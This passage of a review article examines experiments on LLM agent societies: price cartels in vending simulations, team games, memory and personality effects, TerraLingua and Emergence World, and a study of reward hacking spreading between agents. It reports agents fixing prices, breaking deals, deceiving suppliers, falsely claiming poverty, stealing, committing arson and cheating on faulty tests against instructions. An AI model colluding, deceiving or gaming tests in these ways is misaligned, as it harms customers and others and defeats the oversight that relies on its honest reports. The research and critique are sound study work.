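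Whether enforcement helped buyers is less clear. The grades measure how far firms specialize and how concentrated each market is, not prices. The 80-and-5 split would therefore be graded as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less under it than under competition. Profits also raise doubts, because at Lin and colleagues' costs, the firms without rules earned as much in a whole run as two competing firms would in about 28 rounds. The agents could see up to 30 past rounds, so if the runs lasted at least that long, these firms earned less than competing firms would have.

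The monitoring program also penalized much the same specialization that the grades measure. The experiment therefore shows that fines can change a behavior when a written ban does not, but it does not show that the fines stopped firms from overcharging.

### Rivals that talk

The firms in these markets could not talk to each other. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) let rivals talk and looked for *spontaneous cooperation*, which they define as agents cooperating without being instructed or prompted to. In one scenario, two firms exchanged messages and set prices. The researchers took the price the firms settled on, at their customers' expense, as the sign of cooperation.

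In another experiment, 24 agents running on GPT-4 each picked a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won $1, and if several agents tied, each got $1. All 24 could therefore win by picking the same number, which would cost the organizer $24 instead of $1. The more rounds of discussion the agents had, the closer together their numbers were. When prompted to cooperate, they all chose the same number after one round. Agents running on Claude 3 Sonnet also converged after one round but then drifted apart, because they discussed abstract strategies rather than specific numbers.

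Wu and colleagues interpret the convergence as agents gradually discovering that cooperation benefits them. However, they measured convergence by how similar the numbers were, so agents that copied one another would have produced the same result.

### A year of selling drinks

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, is closer to running a real business. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, in July 2026 the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were.

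Agents in the Arena have often made price agreements and often broken them. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early round. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later round in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. If 90 buyers split evenly at the agreed price, each seller earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If all 90 buy from Sol because it is cheapest, Sol earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. The agreement would have cost customers money, and Sol hurt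 the other sellers by breaking it.

Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's balance as $11,182, but that is its average when it ran a machine alone. The table compares final balances in the two versions. Its solo results come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* for the July models and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) for the September ones.

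| Model | Arena round | Alone | Against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model made less money against rivals than alone, whether or not the rivals tried to fix prices. In September, none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped forming cartels. The line-up also changed from round to round, so a model's behavior may depend on its competitors.

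### Teams that compete

Competition can also make agents more cooperative, at least towards their own side. One theory of human cooperation holds that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups each support cooperation weakly on their own but strongly together. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this theory with six agents that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the agents. Either player could end a match early.

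In the first condition there were no teams, and every agent played every other. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, the teams still competed, but agents played both teammates and rivals. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves over all rounds and in the first round of a match, when agents did not know who their opponent was.

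| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals | First round: no teams | First round: rivals only | First round: teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 | 23 | 32 | 27 | 26 | 39 |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21 | 13 | 43 | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 | 59 | 55 | 61 | 71 | 65 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates than with rivals. This favoritism hurt the rival team. Cogito treated teammates and rivals almost alike, and it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

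The goal in the prompt may explain much of this result. Tonini and Galke told agents to seek the highest personal score in the first condition, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. In a match between teammates, cooperating always earns the team more points, so an agent that wants its team to score well faces no dilemma. If the teammate cooperates, cooperating earns the team 6 points and defecting earns it 5. If the teammate defects, cooperating earns the team 5 points and defecting earns it 2. These agents may simply have been following instructions, like the agents in the Energy Society whose donations depended on a group goal.

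The mix of opponents could explain the higher first-round cooperation in the combined condition, even though agents could not yet tell teammates from rivals. Two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, compared with none in the rivals-only condition, so cooperating with a stranger was more likely to help the team. A fairer test would give agents the same group goal and the same opponents, with and without a rival team to beat.

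Hansen and colleagues cite a debate experiment in which competitive pressure to survive made agents compete too hard and perform worse at the task. Within each of Tonini and Galke's tournaments, all agents ran on the same model, so the results do not cover conflicts that can arise in populations that mix models.

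## Experiments that vary personality, memory and food supply together

Most of the experiments described so far changed one factor and held the others fixed. This shows the factor's effect in one setting, but the effect may differ in another. For example, a suspicious agent may do far more harm among neighbors that remember past encounters than among neighbors that forget them. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Finding one requires varying both factors in the same world.

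Three experiments from 2026 come closest to varying personality, memory and food supply together. The Social Particle Swarm combines personality with memory. TerraLingua changes personality, memory and food in a world where agents can starve. The third experiment is a society of fifty agents that only talk. It has no food, but its researchers swapped personas and memories between agents to see which of the two an agent's behavior follows.

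### Personality and memory on a crowded plane

In the Social Particle Swarm, agents move around a plane, and the distance between two agents represents how close their relationship is. Earlier versions used simple programs as agents. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki replaced them with 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The plane is a square 500 units wide, and an agent that crosses one edge reappears at the opposite edge. At each of 500 steps, every agent chooses to cooperate or defect, moves up to 20 units, and plays the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within 50 units.

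If two agents both cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, each loses 1. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 2. The program divides each payoff by one plus the distance between the agents, so a cooperator 10 units from a defector loses 2/11, or about 0.18 points, while two cooperators 20 units apart earn 1/21, or about 0.05 points each. Because agents lose points when both defect, an agent surrounded by defectors would score higher alone.

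Agents can move away from a bad partner, but they can't cooperate with one neighbor while defecting against another, because each agent makes a single choice that applies to everyone in range. An agent that defects to punish one neighbor also defects against any cooperative neighbors in range.

The prompt contains the agent's position and score. For each neighbor, it also lists the neighbor's current move and the agent's last encounters with that neighbor, including the points the agent won or lost. Hishiki and colleagues varied the number of remembered encounters from zero to three. They gave each agent random Big Five scores between 0 and 1, centered on 0.5, which the prompt describes as the human average. The agents' only goal was to maximize the total payoff. The table shows averages over ten runs.

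| Remembered encounters | Cooperation rate | Neighbors per agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | Cooperators gathered in a large, stable group |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.75 | Groups formed and collapsed repeatedly |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.65 | Early groups gave way to isolation |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.48 | Defectors scattered across the plane |

Agents at random positions would have about 3.1 neighbors each. When agents remembered two or three encounters, they were slightly farther apart than they would be at random positions.

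This resembles the memory curse, although cooperation started high in the swarm and was usually low in Liu and colleagues' games when agents saw no history. The difference arises partly because an agent without memory in the swarm still sees what each neighbor is doing now. An agent with one visible round in Liu and colleagues' games knew roughly the same, and cooperation there often peaked at that point. Cooperation fell much more steeply in the swarm, where one remembered encounter cut it by 64 percentage points. Since each remembered encounter also lists the points won or lost, agents may have reacted to seeing their losses as much as to having a longer history.

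### Why personalities made memory more harmful

When Hishiki and colleagues removed the personality scores, cooperation fell much less as memory increased, from 96.2% with no memory to 50.9% with three remembered encounters. Personalities lowered cooperation by 6 percentage points among agents with no memory and by 43 points among those that remembered three encounters. The results without personalities are averages of only three runs, so it is uncertain how much memory changes the effect of personality.

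Hishiki and colleagues attribute this result to distrustful agents. Random personality scores make some agents anxious or disagreeable, and these agents defect more readily. A defection would otherwise matter only while it lasts, but memory lets neighbors hold it against the defector and defect in turn.

An example in the paper shows how distrust can spread. An agent with a neuroticism score of 0.8 had one cooperative neighbor and one that had just exploited it. It wrote that it was "anxious about being exploited", switched to defection and moved away from the defector. But its choice to defect applied to both neighbors, so the cooperative one now had an undeserved defection in its memory. With the distribution of scores that Hishiki and colleagues used, only about 3 in 100 agents would have a neuroticism score of 0.8 or more.

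The scores could also have lowered cooperation across the whole population. If Gemini is highly agreeable by default, as Sakai and colleagues' GPT models seemed to be, describing an agent as average by human standards makes it less agreeable than it would be without a description. Giving every agent a score of 0.5 on all traits would help separate this effect from the influence of a distrustful minority.

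The trait correlations come from the runs in which agents remembered one encounter. They suggest that agreeableness mattered more for cooperation than neuroticism did. Agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between agents, while neuroticism correlated at −0.23, which accounts for about 5%. Agreeable agents also had slightly more neighbors and moved less, while extraverted agents moved much more, with a correlation of 0.58.

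People who played an earlier online version of the game behaved like the agents in some respects. Agreeable players formed groups and moved less, and extraverted players moved more. But neurotic people often switched between cooperating and defecting, whereas neurotic agents withdrew and switched slightly less than others. Agents were prompted to explain each decision in terms of their personality, so some of these correlations may reflect obedience to the prompt, as in the two-player games with assigned traits.

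### Negative memories and a withdrawn comparison

Hishiki and colleagues looked for signs of distrust in the agents' written reasons. They collected sentences containing words such as "past", "previous" and "remember", and used a small language model to rate their tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average rating fell from about +0.85 without memory to −0.45 with three remembered encounters. In the first 30 steps, it fell from +0.4 to −0.1.

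The paper concludes that Gemini interprets its memories more negatively as its memory gets longer. However, agents with longer memories also lived among more defectors, and a sentence reporting a defection sounds negative however the agent interprets it. Looking only at the first 30 steps reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the populations could already differ by then. A better test would give agents the same history, cut to different lengths.

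An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite trend for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Its cooperation rate rose from 27.9% without memory to 76.6% with three remembered encounters. The revised version omits these results "pending further validation". One odd result was that Gemma's agents without memory had 23.9 neighbors on average, although they mostly defected and defectors lose points by standing close together.

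Gemini's defectors tended to drift left and its cooperators towards the upper right, perhaps because the model tended to produce certain numbers when choosing an angle. A habit of moving in the same direction would have helped cooperators stay together regardless of strategy.

### A world with food, death and written objects

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, places agents in a world where they can die, unlike agents in the swarm, which can only lose points. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each. An agent uses one unit per step and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Having a child uses 50 units. To live for 100 steps and have one child, a founding agent must find about 100 more units, or ten typical pieces of food.

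Agents see only their surroundings. They can message nearby agents, give them energy or steal it from them. One agent gains exactly what the other loses, so a gift can save an agent from starving but, unlike a gift in the donor game, cannot increase the group's total.

Each agent has scores for the Big Five personality traits, honesty, dominance and the desire to reproduce. Children inherit these scores with random changes, so a population's mix of traits can drift over generations. The standard prompt sets no goal and leaves agents free to explore, cooperate, compete or fight. All agents run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model.

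Agents can also leave written objects, which the researchers call *artifacts*. Each has a name and a text of up to 500 tokens, and can remain on the grid after its author dies. The text enters the prompt of any agent that carries the artifact or stands on the same square. Agents can edit, exchange and destroy artifacts, so later generations may expand a note about food into a guide.

The researchers compared eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps each.

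| Condition | Difference from the core setting | Average steps until the population died out or the run ended | Written objects per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None: scarce food, one past step visible, personalities | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Long memory | 20 past steps visible | 755 | 2.84 |
| No personality | No trait scores | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart |
| No motivation | Prompt contains only the rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
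| Creative | Prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Artifact cost | Each object costs 10 units of energy | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart |
| Inert | Agents cannot read objects | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread food and 20 past steps visible | 419 | 3.70 |

Changing one paragraph of the prompt affected survival more than changing memory or food supply. Agents whose prompt urged them to create wrote almost twice as many objects as those in the core setting, but they neglected food and reproduction. Their populations lasted barely longer than a single agent's maximum lifespan.

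### More generous agents in shorter-lived populations

Populations lasted less than half as long when agents could see 20 steps instead of one. The researchers attribute this to cognitive load, the difficulty of making good decisions from a longer prompt. This is plausible for a medium-sized model, but they did not measure load directly. In the Energy Society, by contrast, average survival time hardly changed when agents lost their memory.

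In TerraLingua, agents with longer memory gave energy away more often than agents in most other conditions. The researchers suggest that a longer record helped them keep up exchanges with the same partners. But survival was worse with longer memory, so whether it seems good for this society depends on which outcome is measured.

Long memory also did not clearly hinder what the researchers call culture. They used a language model, the AI Anthropologist, to trace which written objects built on earlier ones. The longest chain of these objects averaged 200 links with long memory and 175 in the core setting, even though the long-memory populations had less than half as much time. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that longer memory did not improve cultural development.

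### Aggression when food is plentiful

In the Abundance condition, where agents had plenty of food, the AI Anthropologist found about nine cases of sustained hostility for every 100 agents, more than in any other condition except Inert. Agents also defended territory more often. One reported taking 20 units from a neighbor and continuing to "assert dominance in the area". The researchers conclude that plentiful food encourages agents to defend their own patch, while moderate scarcity encourages them to coordinate.

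Comparing Abundance with the core setting cannot isolate the effect of food, because agents under Abundance also have longer memory. The Long memory condition is a better comparison, since agents in both conditions see 20 past steps. Populations lasted 755 steps under Long memory and 419 under Abundance, and aggression was higher under Abundance, so food may have contributed to both differences. But Abundance both increased the amount of food and spread it evenly instead of in a few concentrated patches, so any effect of food could come from either change or both.

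Agents may also have fought more because they met more often. Under Abundance, about 15% of possible pairs of agents interacted at some point, compared with 5% in the Inert condition. The researchers counted hostile episodes per agent, not per meeting, so the count could rise even if each meeting was no more hostile. Moroni and colleagues, who counted attacks per decision among GPT-4o-mini agents, found slightly less aggression when food was plentiful.

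### What happened without personalities

Removing the trait scores affected TerraLingua's written culture less than removing cooperation-lowering personalities affected the swarm. Without these scores, agents wrote texts as complex as those in the core setting, rating 0.68 on a scale that combines rare vocabulary, unpredictability and sentence structure. Texts in the Inert condition rated 0.60.

An appendix to *TerraLingua* shows that objects in populations without personalities had more links to earlier objects than those in the core setting, but the links were spread more evenly. In the core setting, a few central objects drew on many earlier ones and inspired many later ones.

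Personality may help create such central texts by giving agents a reason to divide up tasks. In one population, agents summarized several earlier guides for particular traits in a single guide, which assigned exploration to agents with high openness and safety to those with high neuroticism. Such a guide would have no purpose in a population without trait scores. This is only a possible explanation, and the researchers do not discuss whether agents without personalities were more or less cooperative.

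### When agents cannot read one another's writing

In the Inert condition, agents could still write objects, but nobody could read them. These populations lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average, and were the most aggressive. Agents stole energy far more often than in any other condition, and the AI Anthropologist found fewer cases of altruism. Agents still wrote an average of 3.29 objects each, but the longest chain of related objects averaged only 51 links.

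The researchers conclude that readable objects support cooperation by preserving agreements and shared knowledge. The increase in theft is good evidence for this because the program logs every theft. The AI Anthropologist's labels for tool use and collective memory are weaker evidence. They partly refer to the use of written objects, so they would appear less often without those objects even if agents cooperated just as much.

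The researchers also report that Inert populations split into more communities, 16.6 on average, with fewer connections between agents. But they combined all interactions from each run, and an agent lives for at most 100 steps. A 2,000-step run contains many generations that could never have met, so longer runs will tend to have more communities and a smaller share of connected pairs.

It is less clear why the most aggressive populations survived longest. The researchers suggest that agents without other agents' texts in their prompts had less to process. Another possibility is that readable objects can spread harmful ideas as well as useful ones.

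Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a run in which an agent left a note at the start warning of unknown dangers. Other agents repeated and strengthened the warning, and by step 35 one note read "ALL FOOD AREAS ARE FATAL". No such danger existed. Agents gave one another energy so that they could write more warnings, and the population starved although food was abundant.

In another run, an agent claimed a territory at the first step and demanded obedience. Its opponents founded a "peace alliance" with a written charter, and the two sides captured and recaptured one marker 31 times. For about 70 steps, agents wrote manifestos and ate and reproduced little.

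Written objects also helped cooperation last. One community followed a shared document called CollaborationStrategy01 for more than 35 generations. When an agent began spreading false information, others destroyed its misleading objects, told their neighbors to stick to the document, and took energy from the agent to discourage further disruption.

Counts of gifts and thefts can mislead, because in these cases gifts kept the food panic going and thefts helped enforce cooperative rules. In a third case, two agents signed an agreement and exchanged 74 units of energy in 13 transfers over 39 steps. The AI Anthropologist concluded that the exchange sustained both agents beyond what either could have achieved alone. Transfers create no energy, so this could be true only if gifts arrived when the recipient was short of energy.

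Cognizant selected these stories for an announcement that it was opening the world to the public, so they are weak evidence of how often such events occur. In a follow-up on the public version, Cognizant (2026) reported that one family line had passed on a habit of writing poetry for about 28 generations and produced nearly 6,000 poems.

### The same society, ten times

Chance can strongly affect results based on five runs per condition. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, started the same society of fifty agents ten times to see which results would recur. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each had a fixed persona, wrote its own memory, and could use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents had no task and nothing to gain or lose.

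In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then kept in touch with only a few. Alisch and colleagues defined a *sustained dyad* as two agents with contact in at least seven consecutive hours. Reading the other's post counted as contact. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became sustained dyads in the first 56 hours.

Twenty-three pairs of agents each became sustained dyads in at least four of the ten runs. Alisch and colleagues compared this with a chance model that kept each agent's number of lasting partners but shuffled who those partners were. The model predicted about 12 such pairs, so the recurrence cannot come only from some agents being more sociable than others.

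Similar personalities did not explain which pairs recurred. The distance between two agents' answers to personality questionnaires had practically no relation to whether they stayed in touch, and pairs with similar persona descriptions formed only slightly more often. These results do not show whether agreeable agents make better partners, or whether certain different personalities suit each other.

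The emotions and traits that agents expressed when they first met were more informative about which pairs would become sustained dyads. Alisch and colleagues scored the agents' messages for 11 emotions and 241 traits, using directions in a model's activations like those researchers use to steer models. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits in their first two hours were 1.24 to 1.30 times as likely as the average pair to become sustained dyads in any given hour of contact. For pairs with clearly mismatched traits, this ratio was as low as 0.59.

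However, a simpler measure, how much and how evenly the agents communicated early on, predicted lasting contact better. Alisch and colleagues trained statistical models on nine runs and tested them on the tenth, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model based on communication before and during those first hours scored 0.75, compared with 0.65 for first-contact expression and 0.55 for similarity in persona text. Adding expression to the communication model hardly improved it. Agents that talk a lot at first may simply continue a conversation that already fills their memory.

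Most of the measured features of these societies were similar across runs. The researchers counted a feature as stable if its variation between runs was less than 71% of its average, and 32 of the 37 features met this standard. This limit is generous, but the median variation among the 31 features they plotted was only 17%.

The recurrence of particular pairs did not replicate with a different model, Llama 4 Scout. In ten runs, no pair became a sustained dyad in four or more, although the chance model predicted about two such pairs. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task or scarce resources to keep more connections. Agents in their world give up nothing by staying in contact, so lasting contact is not evidence that they would cooperate in a social dilemma.

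### Exchanging personas and memories

To compare the effects of persona and memory, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to another run. They saved copies of the agents at several points and swapped either the copies' persona prompts or their memories. Each altered copy then completed a set of 40 tasks outside the running world, so the test did not affect the other agents.

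The distance from the typical ordinary agent combines 105 measurements from these tasks. It is 0 at the center of the ordinary population and 1 at the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached. The table shows averages over 20 ordinary agents.

| Persona | Memory | Distance | Share of the way to the authoritarian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 | 0% |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.604 | 59% |
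| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.567 | 53% |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.898 | 100% |

Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average difference was small, at 0.037, but one that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. All 20 comparisons used the same authoritarian agent as the donor, and another donor might have a more influential persona or a less distinctive memory.

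The exchange also does not completely separate persona from experience. An authoritarian agent chooses what to remember and records it in its own words, so its memory contains some of its persona. This may be why each exchange alone moved an agent more than halfway. In a persistent society, a persona can therefore keep influencing an agent through the agent's old notes after someone rewrites the prompt.

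Alisch and colleagues tested whether this also happens in a running world. They swapped the memories and conversation histories of the authoritarian agent and an ordinary one, kept their personas the same, and continued the simulation for 24 hours. The authoritarian agent had already fallen silent before the swap. Afterward, the ordinary agent took no actions, compared with 49 when the simulation continued without the swap. The authoritarian agent took four, compared with none before.

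A second swap exchanged the memories and histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their names and personas unchanged. With Leonard's memory and history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 when the run continued without the swap. Mary, Leonard's closest partner, stopped writing to Leonard and began writing to Jacquelynn instead.

In another continuation, Alisch and colleagues swapped only the personas of the same two agents. This changed the agents' activity levels about as much as the average swap of memory and history did, but had little effect on whether they posted publicly or sent private messages. These live tests involved only two pairs of agents. The memory swaps also transferred recent conversations along with longer-term memory, so their effect could come from either.

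### Combinations still missing

The swarm's results show how an experiment that varies only one factor can mislead. Testing only agents without memory would have made personality seem almost irrelevant. Memory lowered cooperation by 82 points among agents with personalities but by only 45 points among those without, and testing only agents with personalities would have hidden that difference.

TerraLingua varied all three factors but did not combine them fully. Two settings for each factor make eight combinations, of which the study tested four:

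| Personalities | Visible past | Food | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 step | Scarce | Core |
| Yes | 20 steps | Scarce | Long memory |
| No | 1 step | Scarce | No personality |
| Yes | 20 steps | Abundant | Abundance |

The most useful missing combination is abundant food with short memory and personalities. Comparing it with the core setting would show the effect of food supply when memory stays the same, and comparing it with Abundance would show whether well-fed agents become more aggressive when they can remember past thefts. A population with long memory and no personalities would show whether personality makes memory more harmful in TerraLingua, as it did in the swarm. Testing all eight combinations five times each would take 40 runs, as many as the researchers ran for their eight conditions.

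## Which model runs the agents, and who their neighbours are

The Social Particle Swarm and TerraLingua each used a single model for all their agents, so neither experiment shows how much its results depended on that model. GovSim's results suggest that the choice of model matters, since some models kept the shared stock from running out for a year and others used it up in the first month. An agent's behavior may also depend on which models run its neighbors.

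Akkil and colleagues examined both influences in the five worlds of Emergence World. Each world had ten agents and ran for 15 days, and all five had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four worlds used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models.

### How agents live in Emergence World

Agents must spend credits to recharge their energy before it runs out. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more in a contest held every few days, where agents present their recent achievements and their neighbours vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to 10 credits, which can leave the victim unable to recharge.

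An agent has three memories: a log that the program fills and the agent can search, a diary that the agent writes, and a file in which the agent labels its relationships.

A town hall proposal passes once 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal in a world of ten agents needs six more votes.

### Five worlds compared

The table shows how the worlds ended. The crime totals count punches, thefts and arson, and come from Akkil and colleagues' first announcement of the study. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in credits, from 0 (all agents have the same amount) towards 1 (one agent has everything).

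| World | Survivors | Crimes | Voting | Gini coefficient | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favor | 0.48 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favor | 0.51 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes, about 55% in favor | 0.59 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few votes | – | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | – | 0 |

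Crime and survival were largely unrelated. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they neglected their own survival and all died within seven days. Grok's agents committed about 46 crimes a day and died out after about four days. Gemini's agents committed the most crimes, yet all of them survived.

The Claude world was the most orderly, but it also had the most confirmed deceptions, nearly all of them false claims of poverty. The count exaggerates the number of separate lies, because a false claim sent to five neighbors counts five times. Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude world's 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping. The voting rule may partly explain the rate, because proposals passed automatically after six further votes in favor. The Claude world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so agents that might have objected often had no need or chance to vote.

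The inequality figures are hard to compare because they cover only survivors. The mixed world had three survivors, and their Gini coefficient of 0.59 means, by the usual formula, that one of them held about 90% of the credits. Yet agents in that world also gave away the most, 4.44 credits per agent per day, against 1.40 in the Gemini world and 0.81 in the Claude world.

### The same models among strangers

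The mixed world contained three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The table compares the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in the mixed world with the share in the model's own world.

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
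| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's behaviour partly follows the norms of the agents around it. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system of agents, not just of each model.

Their main example of a well-behaved agent changing is Kade, a Claude agent in the role of risk researcher. On day 10, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and burned the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The two Claude agents committed no other violations in more than 8,000 actions. All three violations targeted the agent that had attacked Kade, so they look more like retaliation than adopting a neighbor's norms.

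Grok's tenfold drop is much larger. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority", although elsewhere they say that the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions are partly right, because Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the violations, while most of the other agents rarely broke a rule.

Grok may have looked more peaceful in the mixed world partly because it had more peaceful roles there. The resource strategist's prompt suggests ways to "destabilize rivals", and the conflict mediator's prompt recommends physical confrontations. In the Grok world, Grok ran both agents, and both joined the first day's fighting. In the mixed world, Gemini ran them, while Grok ran a scientist, an architect of new tools and an intelligence specialist. A fairer comparison would follow those three roles in both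 worlds.

### How much the five worlds can show

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the makers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok world does not fit this account. An agent there threw the first punch within hours, the victim hit back at once, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

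The prompts probably contributed. Every agent has an "influence" need that it must keep replenishing, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, but adds that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool's description tells agents to use it only if their character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Models may differ partly because they follow different parts of these mixed instructions.

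The choice of models also favors Claude. Akkil and colleagues describe the four as matched by cost, but three are the makers' "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions. Affonso, whose comparison of 25 models appears below, places Claude Sonnet in Anthropic's frontier tier and the smaller Claude Haiku in its budget tier. The Grok version also did not reason before answering.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that the overall pattern held, but they publish numbers from only one run of each. Those numbers are also inconsistent. The announcement lists 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper lists 237, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The contrast between no crimes and hundreds is too large for such errors to explain. Smaller differences, including the slight rise in Claude's violations, could easily be chance, and Akkil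 and colleagues make no causal claims about the models.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026) tested neighbors' influence in a more controlled way in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in writing before running it.

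Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Suppose a function should double its input, but the test expects 7 when the input is 3. A correct function returns 6 and fails. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, where the program marked code as accepted if it passed the tests.

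Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody had planted these cheats, so the agents that saw one may also have worked on problems that invited cheating. Vaid therefore ran experiments that controlled what each agent saw. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

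The teammate's cheat gave agents both a method that worked and a sign that cheating was allowed. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that the method mattered too. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated.

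Honest teammates could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. With an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes cheated at a rate of 39%, close to the baseline. The influence passed mostly through the full conversation and hardly at all through notes, which matters for societies whose agents remember through summaries.

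### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings.

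The planted cheater cannot have started most of the cheating. Its six neighbors made up only about 3% of the 191 unplanted agents in a network, yet 11% cheated in the first round after its cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, which suggests that agents can cheat without seeing another agent do it. The spread also depended on the task, because all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The difference between 44% and 2% therefore reflects the kind of problem as well as the neighbors' influence.

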